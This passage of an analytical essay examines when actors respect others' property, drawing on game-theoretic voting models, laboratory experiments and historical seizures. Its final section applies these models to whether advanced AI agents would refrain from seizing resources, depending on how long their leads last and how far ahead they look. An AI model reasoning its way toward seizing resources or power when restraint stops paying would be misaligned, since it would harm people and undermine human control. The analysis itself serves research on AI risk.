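Players 1 and 2 accept some other proposals. In equilibrium the division changes to (3,3,3,0;1), (2,2,2,0;4) or (2,2,0,2;4) and then stays the same. If it changes to (3,3,3,0;1), player 3 keeps what he had, players 1, 2 and 5 gain, and player 4, who was the richest, loses everything. Players 1 and 2 prevent player 5 from taking everything from both player 3 and player 4, but in each outcome they help him take everything from one of them.

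Players 1, 2 and 3 are now safe. If player 5 tries to take player 3's units, he can count on player 4, who has nothing to lose, but he still needs a vote from player 1 or 2. Both will refuse, because players 3 and 4 would then supply the votes to strip players 1 and 2. Their refusal is the kind of restraint that strong property rights require, since either of them could make the seizure succeed by voting for it. Player 4 isn't part of the arrangement, and the others have no reason to give him anything.

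The holdings have to be equal for this to work. If the division were (4,3,2,0;1) instead, player 5 could propose (2,2,2,0;4), and players 3 and 4 would vote for it because they would lose nothing. Player 3 would have no reason to fear being next, since the new division is stable.

Diermeier and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any number of players. If there are n players and a proposal needs k votes, n − k + 1 opponents can block it. In every stable division, the players without a veto form groups of this size, and the members of each group have equal holdings. Any non-veto players left over have nothing. The table shows the result for 101 players, one of whom has a veto.

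| Votes needed | Size of each group | Number of groups | Players left over with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 51 | 1 | 49 |
| 61 | 41 | 2 | 18 |
| 67 | 35 | 2 | 30 |
| 91 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The theorem describes which divisions of wealth can last. Under simple majority rule, 49 of the 100 ordinary players have nothing in any such division. If the veto player needs only one other vote, all 100 can be safe, but only if they are equally rich, because he could buy the vote of anyone who had less than the rest. If every change needs unanimous consent, each player can protect himself, so any division is stable.

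Groups with different holdings may also protect each other, though usually the richer protect the poorer. Suppose that five players share 12 units as (4,4,2,2;0), only player 5 has a veto, and proposals need four votes. If player 3 lost a unit to player 5, the next stable division might be (4,1,1,4;2), in which player 2 has lost three units. So player 2 has a reason to defend player 3, who is poorer. But when a richer player loses a small amount, poorer players are never the next to lose, so they have no reason to defend the rich.

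None of this depends on the conditions in Roko's claim. The players are risk neutral, they produce the same amount whatever happens, and player 5 never loses his veto. He holds back only because he needs other people's votes. A coalition of the weak can therefore protect property even without turnover of power. But if the veto players can pass a proposal without anyone else, the theorem implies that nobody else keeps anything.

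### Safeguards that backfire

Diermeier and colleagues show that giving out more vetoes can make property less safe, even though a veto protects its holder. Suppose the stable division is (3,3,3,0;1) and player 1 is given a veto as well. He no longer needs players 2 and 3 to protect him, so he has no reason to protect them. The two veto players need only one more vote, which player 4 will give for little in return. They may divide all ten units between themselves, or the division may change to (4,1,1,1;3), in which players 2, 3 and 4 form a new group of equals. In that second case, players 2 and 3 lose two units each, and player 4, who had nothing under the old division, gains one.

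Raising the number of votes required from three to four has a similar effect. Seizures become harder, but two opponents can now block a proposal, so players 1 and 2 no longer need player 3 as an ally. They can join players 4 and 5 in stripping him of his property, which leads to (3,3,0,0;4) or (4,4,0,0;2).

These examples are typical. Unless a change requires everyone's consent, giving a veto to any player who owns something makes a stable division unstable. Raising the required majority by one vote does the same if it remains short of unanimity and the groups have different holdings. Both results apply to divisions that were stable before the rules changed. A society that requires four votes from the start can have a stable division such as (1,3,3,1;2), with two protected pairs and nobody left out.

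### Protection that depends on expectations

The players in these examples expect to be safe if a proposal is rejected. Without that expectation, they may give in, as Diermeier and colleagues show in a supplement to their paper. Suppose that players 1 and 2 have one unit each, and player 3 has nothing but holds the only veto and makes all the proposals. He needs one other vote. Everyone expects him to try to take player 2's unit in odd periods and player 1's in even ones. In an odd period, player 1 will lose his unit in the next period however he votes, so a tiny bribe is enough to buy his vote. Player 3 soon has both units.

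Uncertainty about who will make the next proposal can have the same effect. In another example, three players own one unit each and two veto players own nothing. The veto players are equally likely to make the next proposal. One always offers player 1 a second unit for helping to rob the other two owners, and the other veto player makes player 2 the same offer. Whoever accepts loses everything one period later. If player 1 refuses, he has 1 unit today and an even chance of 2 units tomorrow, which is worth 1 + δ. If he accepts, he has 2 units today. He therefore accepts at any δ below 1, because player 2 may help to rob him tomorrow if he refuses.

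Diermeier and colleagues exclude such equilibria by assuming that behaviour depends only on current holdings and that the outcome is the same whoever makes the proposals. They consider the remaining equilibria more robust. But the players in the excluded equilibria are equally patient, and fear of being next can make them betray one another if they think solidarity has already failed.

Protection also depends on how finely property can be divided. With smaller units, a veto player can take property in smaller steps, so the others must be more patient to stop him. Their patience, δ, must exceed about 0.92 with 10 units, 0.990 with 100 and 0.999 with 1,000. In many earlier models of this kind, property was infinitely divisible and one player ended up owning everything.

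### Reacting together

Players may have to defend property without a vote. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights against a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits on their power out of self-interest when they expect citizens to resist together. Coordination is difficult because a ruler can put citizens in different positions by robbing some and rewarding others.

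Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, give a numerical version. A ruler faces two citizens, A and B. If the ruler robs A, A loses 6 units but the ruler gets only 3, because half of the loot is wasted. The ruler gives 1 of those 3 to B as a bribe. The robbery fails only if both citizens resist, and resisting is costly. If the game is played only once, a selfish B takes the bribe, and A gives in because resisting alone is useless.

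If the game continues indefinitely, Weingast's solution is a trigger strategy. Both citizens resist every robbery, whoever the victim is. If either of them ever fails to resist, the ruler robs both in every later period and neither fights back. Suppose that resisting costs 1. By taking the bribe, B gains 1 and saves the cost of resisting, but he then loses 6 in every later period. He resists if

6δ/(1−δ) ≥ 2,

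so he needs a δ of only 0.25. Even if the ruler gave B all 3 units of the loot, a δ of 0.4 would be enough. Solidarity is cheap here because the ruler wastes half of what he takes and B expects to lose a great deal later.

However, Cason and Mui point out that the same game has another equilibrium, in which the ruler robs A in every period and pays B, and neither ever resists. B has nothing to fear, because everyone expects the ruler to keep robbing A. Repetition, which lets citizens punish a ruler, also lets the ruler threaten to make B the victim if B resists to help A. B then has to worry that A, once A is receiving the bribes, won't help B in return.

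In 1680s England, the Tories went from beneficiaries of royal power to victims of it. They supported Charles II when he moved against the Whigs, the rival party, but his successor, James II, turned on them as well. Leaders of both parties then joined in removing James in 1688. Weingast applies the model to this revolution, which produced a Declaration of Rights listing acts that a king must not commit. Each citizen can use such a list to judge which acts the others are likely to regard as grounds for resistance, though it doesn't force anyone to resist.

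### Many lines can hold

B can therefore defend A or be paid to help the ruler, and either role can be part of an equilibrium. Different rules about who counts as an owner can also be part of an equilibrium. An example has two risk-neutral players from the common model, with gains from security of 0.5 and no floor. A coin toss decides which of them holds power in each period. A third person never holds power and produces 0.4 per period, however safe he feels.

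The two players might follow an inclusive rule, under which theft from any of the three leads to collapse. Each of the two then has 1.5 per period. Whoever is strong could take 3.4 today, which is everything that the three produce, but in the collapse he would get 2.4 or nothing, for an average of 1.2. He holds back if

1.5 ≥ 3.4(1−δ) + 1.2δ,

which requires a δ of about 0.86.

They might instead follow an exclusive rule, which protects only the two of them and lets them divide the third person's output. Each then has 1.7 per period, while the gain from breaking the rule is unchanged, so a δ of 0.77 is enough to sustain it. Both rules are self-enforcing if δ is 0.9, but only the exclusive rule is if δ is 0.8. The two players also prefer the exclusive rule. In this example, excluding the third person makes it easier for the other two to respect each other's property.

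When several rules could hold, players may settle on one that stands out, known as a focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that even enemies can settle on a limit this way. In his example of poison gas, "no gas" is easy to recognise and keep, whereas "some gas" leaves both sides guessing how much, where and against whom. By the same reasoning, "no theft" stands out more than "theft only from some people". This favours a rule that protects everyone, provided that a rule protecting only some people is hard to state.

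Precedent works in a similar way, because a seizure can support more than one prediction. An onlooker's fear depends on whether the rule he infers from the seizure also covers him. Suppose that a majority takes the land of a small religious sect. If onlookers think the sect was robbed because it was too weak to resist, every small group has reason for alarm, but if they think it was robbed because its members were heretics, the orthodox have no reason to worry.

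### Slavery among secure owners

American slavery is the standard counterexample to the idea that robbing one group endangers everyone's property. By 1860 it had lasted about two centuries, and nearly four million people in the United States were enslaved. Their owners could buy, sell, mortgage and bequeath them, and federal law required free states to return those who escaped. Yet free citizens had secure title to land, houses and bank deposits, and trade flourished.

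The law that protected owners' property also enforced slavery. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't ban slavery in the western territories, partly on the grounds that a ban would deprive slaveholders of their property without due process of law.

American slavery fits the exclusive rule above. White citizens had the force to maintain slavery and a marker for identifying whom they could enslave without endangering one another. A 1662 law in colonial Virginia made the marker more definite by giving children their mother's status, free or enslaved. A white farmer could be confident that he would never be sold at a slave auction, but kidnappers could sell free Black Americans into slavery. Solomon Northup, a free man from New York, was kidnapped in 1841 and enslaved for twelve years.

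A defender of Roko's claim can reply that coalition lines are rarely so clear. In the First World War, Britain fought Germany, whose emperor was a cousin of the British king. Britain's allies included Japan, and Germany's included the Ottoman Empire. An observer could not have predicted these sides from ancestry or culture. If players can't tell where the next line will run, helping to exclude others is dangerous because they could be excluded next.

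Even a small risk of losing protection can lead a protected player to prefer the inclusive rule. In the example with three people, suppose that the exclusive rule carries some risk in every period that the line will move and permanently leave one of the two protected players with nothing, while the inclusive rule carries no such risk. That player prefers the inclusive rule once the risk exceeds about 1.5 percent per period if δ is 0.9, or about 0.13 percent if δ is 0.99. He still can't change the rule by himself, but he has a reason to support anyone who tries.

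The reply therefore works if, and only if, insiders can imagine ending up on the wrong side of the line. Assadi's argument that an AI will fear being next after humans requires the AI to be unsure which side it will end up on. Slavery shows that a clear line can last for generations, though racial slavery had an unusually visible marker and extensive legal support.

The end of slavery also counts against the view that attacking one kind of property threatens all the others. In 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery nationwide, and slaveholders in the South received no compensation. They saw this as the government seizing one of the country's largest forms of wealth. Yet owners of land, factories and bonds continued to trust their titles, because they understood the amendment as a rule about slavery, not property in general. A society can thus change what people may own without a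 collapse of property rights, whether the change frees people or dispossesses them.

The line between who was protected and who was not moved after the free population had split into two armed sides and one of them needed help. The Union began the war to keep the country together, with no promise to end slavery where it existed. From 1863 it recruited Black soldiers in large numbers, many of them formerly enslaved, and about 180,000 had served by the end of the war. Enslaved people had always had reason to resist, but now a powerful faction had a military reason to ally with them.

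## What do experiments and history show?

In the models, players can work out how much they would lose in a collapse, and they expect others to do the same. Real people may misjudge that loss, or may leave other people's things alone for reasons that aren't in the models. Experimenters can check this by setting the payoffs and paying subjects according to how well they do. The stakes in historical seizures were much higher, but several conditions usually changed at once, so it is harder to say which mattered.

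### Producers and predators

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) had groups of ten students at the University of Pittsburgh play 30 rounds of a game about theft. In each round, every student chose to be a predator or a producer. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them, and predators shared whatever they took. The students couldn't talk to one another, and the instructions used labels such as "Type A" to avoid mentioning stealing.

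If all ten students produced and nobody spent time on defence, the payoff formulas imply that each would earn $6.00 per round. But a lone predator among nine undefended producers would earn $54, so someone would always be tempted to steal. In the single-round equilibrium, seven students are predators and earn 60 cents each. The other three are producers, who spend 70 percent of their time on defence and earn 41 cents each. The average is about 54 cents, an eleventh of the $6.00 each could earn without theft or defence.

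Two of the three groups ended up close to this equilibrium. In the other group, producers spent only 29 percent of their time on defence in the last ten rounds, which made predation even more attractive. Twice in that session all ten students chose to be predators, so nobody produced anything. Most students switched between the two roles and usually chose the one that paid better, given what they expected the others to do.

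The students in this game could have gained enormously from security, but they showed no restraint. One reason is that they knew the game would end after round 30. Nobody can punish a theft in the last round, so selfish players will steal then whatever has happened before. The threat of punishment therefore fails in round 29 too, and so on back to the start. With no known end, the same payoffs would support an equilibrium without theft or defence if δ were at least about 0.90. Ten strangers who can't talk might still fail to reach it.

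In three more sessions, Duffy and Kim added an eleventh student to act as a government, who decided at the start of each round what share of their time all producers had to spend on defence. At 80 percent, predation no longer pays, and everyone earns $1.20 by producing. The governments discovered this after about ten rounds on average, and from then on predators were rare. Unlike Olson's bandit, the government earned the same as a producer, so it had no reason to exploit the people it protected.

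This government protected property by making theft unprofitable. When theft became profitable again, many players stole, even after a long peace. On eight occasions a student government lowered the required defence from 80 to 70 percent. The students said afterwards that they had hoped everyone would keep producing, so that they could lower it further and make everyone richer. Instead, between four and eight of the ten players became predators.

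Earlier experiments varied how effective theft was, which corresponds to m, the decisiveness of guns, in the arms race described earlier. Duffy and Kim report that Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) had pairs of subjects divide their resources between production and appropriation. When appropriation was more effective, the subjects produced less. Under some of the rules, the partners' incomes were also less unequal than their starting resources, as the theory predicts when the poor have less to lose by arming. Carter and Anderton (2001) had one subject set up defences before the other decided whether to attack. More effective attacks again led to more predation.

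### Theft that turns into trade

Subjects who can talk and trade sometimes do better. Much of this work uses an experiment that Crockett, Smith and Wilson designed for *Exchange and Specialization as a Discovery Process* (2006), which originally had no theft. According to the economics website Econlib (2013), each subject sees a house and a field on a screen and decides how to divide his time between making red and blue items. He earns cash for the items "that have been moved to your house". The wording is deliberately vague, and subjects have to discover that they can specialise and exchange. Crockett and colleagues found that many subjects discovered gains from trade, but many never became specialists. The group could reach its maximum earnings only if everyone specialised.

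This is a problem for the argument from gains, because both players in the common model know g, the extra output that security brings. If people have to discover trade before they can value it, they may steal from a neighbour without realising what they are giving up.

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, added theft to this kind of economy. Any subject could take another's items at no cost, and nobody enforced ownership. Some groups still came to respect property. Their members organised themselves, understood the gains from trade, persuaded one another that everyone benefits from avoiding theft, and acted accordingly. Other groups failed under the same rules, as one would expect if respect and collapse are both equilibria.

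Kimbrough and colleagues also gave some groups the option to protect their own goods, and on average these groups did worse. By contrast, Grossman and Kim describe an equilibrium in which fortifications make all claims secure. In a group still trying to build trust, private protection may use up effort that could have gone into production or reaching agreement, or others may take it as a sign that the owner expects theft.

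A public demonstration of the experiment gives some idea of how people reach an agreement. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes an audience laughing as players boldly took each other's items, while students in the chat room joked, coaxed and scolded one another into playing fair. In the common model, players cannot talk and can influence one another only by seizing or holding back.

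In the experiments in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, people again produced and exchanged goods in an economy where theft was costless. In five of the six sessions, they developed a convention of "mutual taking", which allowed exchange to crowd out theft. Mutual taking is trade rather than seizure because people consent to having their goods taken in return for being allowed to take others' goods, although the movement of goods alone could look like robbery.

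A group's history also affects whether it can use the gains from trade. *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* reports on an experimental economy of three separate villages, in which people had to build up a network of exchange to import a good available only abroad. The experimenters gave some groups a history of unenforced property rights. These groups found it harder than the others to develop the personal arrangements that specialisation needs, and they made less use of long-distance trade. Two groups with the same payoffs may therefore end up in different equilibria, and a group that has learned to expect theft may not reach one with strong property rights.

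Peace among the strong can also come at the expense of the weak. In *Competition or Collusion*, some subjects play elites who can fight one another and extract tribute from peasants. The elites fought each other much more when they had greater access to peasants, and extracted much more tribute when their access was limited. Less fighting is therefore poor evidence that everyone's property has become safer. The strong may be following something like the exclusive rule in the three-person example, under which two strong players respect each other and divide what the third produces.

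### When a longer future brings more conflict

Under the trigger strategy, a more patient player shows more restraint because he has more to lose later. Dal Bó (2005) found evidence of this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. People cooperated more when another round was more likely.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, used the same chances of another round in a game where the loser can't retaliate. The players were 72 paid students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who changed partners after each match. Each pair competed for 100 points per round, and each player had to spend 30 points on arms. If both settled, they split the prize equally, so each had 20 points left in every round after buying arms. If either chose to fight, 30 points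 of the first round's prize was lost and a coin toss decided the winner. In later rounds the winner received all 100 points and needed no more arms, while the loser received nothing.

The chance of another round corresponds to δ, and the table shows how it affected the students' choices.

| Chance of another round | Average points from settling | Average points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
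|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future thus led to more conflict, which fits the theory for prizes that give the winner a lasting advantage. The last column also shows that peace is fragile when either side can end it. With no later rounds, students chose to settle 73 percent of the time, but only about half of the pairs had peace.

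Not every student followed the payoffs. Of the 72, five never chose to fight and three always did. A little over half chose to fight more often at both higher chances of the game continuing, 0.5 and 0.75, than when it was certain to end. Overall, the difference between 0.5 and 0.75 was small. Fighting rose from 51 to 73 percent in one of the three sessions but hardly changed in the other two.

The result also depends on the cost of arms. Settling leaves both players armed forever, while fighting lets the winner disarm. If arms had cost nothing, settling would have been worth 15 points more than fighting on average, whatever the chance of another round. The experiment therefore supports the theory that a costly armed peace can be worse than war, but it is weaker evidence about a peace in which both sides could disarm. An unarmed peace would also be risky, because a player who secretly kept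 his weapons could win for certain.

McBride and Skaperdas also describe an experiment by Tingley (2011) that tested Fearon's argument about declining powers. The players bargained in each period, and one side's power was going to fall. A longer future again made conflict more likely, but here because of the coming shift in power rather than because the winner could disarm.

These experiments support both effects of patience in the models. Which one dominates seems to depend on whether a victim can still punish the seizer afterwards. But none of the experiments on theft and conflict described here varied q, the chance that a strong player stays strong from one period to the next. Tingley's comes closest, but there power shifts in only one direction. None of these experiments varied γ or g either, for instance by comparing subjects with a known dislike of risk or by raising the gains from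 trade alone. Roko's claim is mainly about these three quantities, so the experiments test it less directly than they test the mechanism around it.

### Buying and taking Indian land

In North America, settlers sometimes bought land from Indian nations and sometimes took it by force. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, explain the choice by comparing the costs of the two methods. When settlers had to do their own fighting, buying land was often cheaper than going to war for it. A standing army passed much of the cost of war to taxpayers elsewhere, who wouldn't get the land. In their counts, treaties were common and battles few in the early decades of the United States, but battles became far more frequent after the mid-nineteenth century, when the army had grown. Congress stopped making treaties with Indian nations in 1871.

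Many treaties followed a military defeat or the threat of one, so a treaty isn't proof of a voluntary sale. Even Thomas Jefferson's policy as president was meant to transfer land. Assadi presents it as an attempt to move Indians from hunting to modern farming, so that they would need less land and could part with most of it without harm. But Jefferson also wrote to a territorial governor in 1803 that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay off the debts. His policy resembles a regular tribute more than strong property rights.

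The Cherokee did much of what Jefferson had wanted. By 1830 many of them had farms, and the nation had a written constitution and a newspaper. President Andrew Jackson's government still decided to move them west of the Mississippi. Georgia distributed Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave. Thousands died. Becoming more productive didn't protect the Cherokee, because the settlers could farm the land without them.

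Assadi argues that taking all the land may not have served American interests, since other tribes became less willing to trust offers of negotiation and the wars that followed were costly. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that these consequences could have deterred the seizure. In the common model, the player who seizes also suffers the collapse, but a Georgian who won a Cherokee farm in the lottery kept it, while soldiers fought the later wars in the west and taxpayers funded them.

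By then, few people expected power to shift back to the Indian nations. They had been strongest while Britain, France and Spain competed for allies on the continent. The War of 1812 was the last in which they had a European power on their side, and the population of the United States grew from about 4 million in 1790 to 31 million in 1860. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh tried to unite the nations against further land sales and fought alongside the British in the War of 1812. This fits Fearon's account of a declining side that fights while it still has a chance.

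The Indian nations had furs, military help and other things to trade, but these mattered less as settlement spread and the European rivals left. The seizure of their land gave other tribes reason to distrust American promises, but white landowners saw no threat to their own titles. The lottery depended on those titles being secure, because a stolen farm was worth more to its new owner if nobody could take it from him. As with slavery, the seizure of one group's property was compatible with strong protection for another's.

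### Tasmania

The British settled Tasmania in 1803. Assadi calls this the most plausible case of a total expropriation that clearly benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and the gap in military technology between the British and the Tasmanians was far larger than in most conquests.

The Aboriginal Tasmanians couldn't expect this gap to close, and they had little that the colonists wanted to buy. Sealers on the coast traded with some of them, but the wool growers inland wanted pasture and could use convicts as shepherds, so the land would yield just as much for them without its owners.

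The weaker side could still fight back. In the war of the 1820s and early 1830s, Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists. In 1830, Governor George Arthur sent a line of more than 2,000 men across the settled districts to drive Aboriginal people out, but it captured only two. Aboriginal resistance made the seizure of land harder but didn't stop it, partly because the colony could replace its losses and Aboriginal people couldn't replace theirs.

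After the line failed, the colonial government relied largely on negotiation, although Assadi says this was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. Arthur's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to leave their land, and the government sent them to Flinders Island, where many died. In 1846 a group of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, insisting that they had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur and had kept their side of it. On their account, the two sides could make an agreement but faced a commitment problem, because once the Tasmanians had left their land, they had no way to make the government keep its promises.

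Assadi also says that the Tasmanians gradually died out. That was long the common view, but thousands of people in Tasmania today have Aboriginal ancestors, many of them through women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait.

Arthur later regretted that the colony had not made a treaty at the start. But the colonists' titles to the land were secure, and they had no reason to think they would be dispossessed next. So the colonists were sure to stay strong and did not need the owners, and others could treat the seizure as irrelevant to their own property. Under these conditions, none of the models' arguments for restraint gives a selfish player a reason to hold back.

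Most conquerors took less. Assadi notes that the British didn't confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and that even the Mongols and the Spanish conquistadors left the conquered with some property. Assadi thinks the amount taken tends to depend on the difference in sophistication between the two sides. It may also depend on how useful the owners are to the conqueror. British revenue in India depended on farmers who worked the land and local elites who collected the rent, so removing them would have cost the British a great deal. A conqueror who spares owners for this reason resembles Olson's settled bandit, and his subjects' property isn't strong in the sense defined earlier.

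### A seizure of almost everything

Assadi's main example of the damage seizure can do is "War Communism" in Russia. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and suppressed private trade. By 1921, large-scale industry produced about a fifth as much as before the First World War. The wars explain part of the decline, but requisitions also gave peasants little reason to grow more than they needed.

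The Bolsheviks were fighting a civil war they might have lost, but uncertainty about keeping power didn't restrain them. One possible reason is that they expected to be killed if they lost, so the prospect of living as a weak but protected minority meant little to them. They also misjudged the costs. Assadi cites Trotsky's recollection that in 1918 Lenin expected socialism to rule within half a year and to make their state the greatest in the world. A player who thinks g is negative will seize even if he is patient.

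In 1921 Lenin replaced requisitions with a fixed tax and let peasants sell what was left. Production recovered, but the state could still change the terms. At the end of the decade, Stalin's government forced the peasants into collective farms. The rulers had switched from plunder to taxation because of the losses plunder caused, as Olson's theory predicts, but the peasants' property remained insecure.

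### Foreign oil

An oil company that drills abroad can expect to lose power to the host government. Before the company invests, the government needs its money and engineers. Once the wells are producing, the company can't move them, and the government can seize them with little risk of a fight.

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was high and when political institutions were weak. The pattern also holds within individual countries over time, so lasting differences between countries don't fully explain it. In their theory, governments sometimes nationalise when prices are high even though doing so is inefficient.

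The first trigger-strategy example helps to explain why a high price matters. Suppose that a government and a company each receive 10 per year from an oil field. If the government seizes the field, it gets all 20 this year but only 8 in each later year, because it lacks the company's skills. With a δ of 0.9, respecting the contract is worth 100 and seizure is worth 92. If the price doubles for this year only, respecting the contract is worth 20 + 90 = 110 and seizure is worth 40 + 72 = 112, so the government seizes the field. If the price doubled permanently, both values would double and the government would still respect the contract, so the temptation comes from a price that is unusually high today compared with later years.

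Oil companies tried to deter nationalisation by acting together. After Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, the large international companies refused to handle it, and the country's oil exports almost stopped. In 1953 the American and British secret services helped overthrow the prime minister who had led the nationalisation. Such punishment was harder to repeat in the 1970s because many governments were taking over their oil industries at about the same time, and they had more engineers of their own and more buyers to choose from.

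Governments and companies both learned from these cases. Each government that nationalised and kept its oil made the policy look safer to others. The companies put more money into places such as Alaska and the North Sea, and foreign investors increasingly relied on treaties that let them take a government to international arbitration. So a seizure can encourage other seizers as well as warn potential victims, but the argument from precedent usually mentions only the warning. Foreign oil companies are also an easily recognised group, so a local shop owner could see their losses as no threat to him.

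The study of oil comes closer to testing the models than the other historical evidence here. It covers many countries over several decades, including years in which governments could have seized oil assets and didn't. The effect of price supports the idea that a player compares today's loot with later losses. Institutions also matter, but courts or parliaments that can block a president from seizing an oil field are in a sense enforcers, so their effect doesn't show that a ruler would hold back out of self-interest alone.

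### What these cases can't settle

The other historical cases are a selection. People record a massacre or a confiscation more often than a year in which a strong neighbour took nothing, which makes restraint seem rarer than it was. But groups that lost everything early on may have left few records, which would make restraint seem more common. With only a handful of cases, we also can't separate causes that occurred together. In Tasmania, lasting superiority coincided with a lack of trade and with settlers who regarded the victims as outsiders, so we can't tell from this case which was decisive.

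Laboratory experiments make the causes easier to separate, but the stakes are small. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, a student who settled when the chance of another round was 0.5 gave up 15 points on average, worth less than 40 cents. They suggest that risk aversion may explain some of these choices. They gave most of the students 240 points at the start, worth $6, so that nobody would go bankrupt. A student with logarithmic utility who cared only about these points would narrowly prefer to settle. If he counted even $10 of total wealth, he would fight. Students who settled from risk aversion must therefore have ignored almost everything they owned outside the laboratory, or been unusually risk-averse.

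This limits what such an experiment can show about the risk aversion in Roko's claim. The claim depends on the fear of being left with very little, but a student who loses keeps his show-up fee and savings, and his life is never at risk. Experimenters could raise the stakes, but they can't ethically threaten subjects with ruin.

People also bring norms into experiments. Neutral labels make it less obvious that a game is about theft, but some subjects may still refrain from taking because they have spent their lives among people who disapprove of stealing. Others may recognise a familiar kind of bargain, even if the instructions don't mention one.

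*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* compared people with simple software agents that lacked this background. The agents followed rules of reciprocity and gradual improvement, set to match human behaviour in an economy with protected property. When theft became possible, the agents no longer matched human behaviour, because people invented mutual taking. Once the experimenters made this convention available to them, the agents adopted it and behaved like the human subjects again.

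## What values would advanced AI agents need to have?

The experiments on people did not vary the quantities that Roko's claim depends on. But the common model shows what values those quantities would need to have for AI agents to respect one another's property, and recent work on language models gives some idea of what the values actually are.

### An illustration in weeks

In this illustration, the strong player is whichever AI leads the field, and each period is a week. Suppose a lead has an even chance of ending within seven weeks. The leader then stays ahead from one week to the next with a probability q of about 0.91, because 0.91⁷ is about one half. Suppose also that each AI has a 50 percent chance of surviving another year and discounts the future only because it might not survive. Its weekly discount factor δ is then about 0.987.

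Under these assumptions, either half of Roko's claim is enough for an AI to hold back. By the earlier threshold formulas, an AI with logarithmic utility and a floor of 0.1 needs a δ of only about 0.80 to do so, even if security adds nothing to output. A risk-neutral AI with no floor needs about 0.98 if security adds 10 percent. The logarithmic AI would therefore hold back if it had a 50 percent chance of lasting a little over three more weeks, whereas the risk-neutral AI would seize if it had less than a 50 percent chance of lasting eight months.

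The table keeps δ at 0.987 and shows what would be enough if leads lasted longer. The risk aversion figures assume a floor of 0.1, and the figures for gains assume no floor.

| Median length of a lead | Risk aversion needed if g = 0 | Gains needed if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.12 | 7% |
| 28 weeks | 0.38 | 22% |
| 3 years | 1.1 | 62% |
| for ever | never enough | 103% |

The assumption that an AI can outlive its lead matters even more. An AI that its developers switch off when a better one appears has no reason to fear being weak later. With no floor, such an AI would hold back only if security more than doubled output.

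### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmark tests into one index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. Among these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score on its index as a change of lead, even if the increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with an uncertainty range of more than ten points. An AI with such a small lead can't rob its rival. The power to seize property would depend on chips, money, factories and access to weapons or computer networks, which the index doesn't measure. Companies and governments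 currently control most of these. The rapid turnover therefore mainly shows that several developers are nearly level, not that the power to seize property changes hands every few weeks.

Turnover is also slower if the players are companies. When o1 overtook o1-mini, the lead stayed with OpenAI, and the two models together led for 194 days, or nearly 28 weeks. If that were typical, the second row of the table would apply, and gains of 10 percent would no longer restrain a risk-neutral player. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. If the players were countries, the bottom half of the table would be a better guide.

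A lead might also last much longer once AIs do the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Whether this would make a small lead decisive depends on how steeply an AI's rate of improvement rises with its capability. If one AI starts 10 percent more capable than another and each improves at a rate proportional to its capability, the leader stays 10 percent ahead. If the rate is instead proportional to the square of capability, the leader is 11 times as capable as the follower by the time the follower's capability has grown tenfold.

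Nothing so dramatic has happened yet. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. But people still direct most AI research, so recent years are weak evidence about a time when they no longer do. In the second kind of growth, anyone four months behind might be unable to compete. One such lead would be enough to end the turnover, whatever the median lead had been before.

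### How far ahead an AI looks

An AI's patience depends on what it regards as itself. An instance (one running copy of a model) may last minutes or days. The model's weights, the numbers that all its copies share, may stay in use for a year or two. A company's line of successive models could last decades. Forethought points out that an instance might care about resources going to other instances as much as about its own, or not at all. The same is true of resources going to a model's successors.

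How much an AI values its successors' holdings makes a large difference to the gains from security needed to restrain it. Suppose an AI values them fully and discounts the future by 10 percent a year, the rate in one of Forethought's examples, so its δ is about 0.998 per week. If it is risk neutral and leads last seven weeks, gains of about 1 percent are enough. An AI that cares only about itself, and has an even chance of being gone in seven weeks, needs gains of 44 percent.

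A model would have a stake in property after losing its lead only if it still held some or cared about someone who did. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but preservation alone would not give a retired model such a stake, because stored weights don't own property or act.

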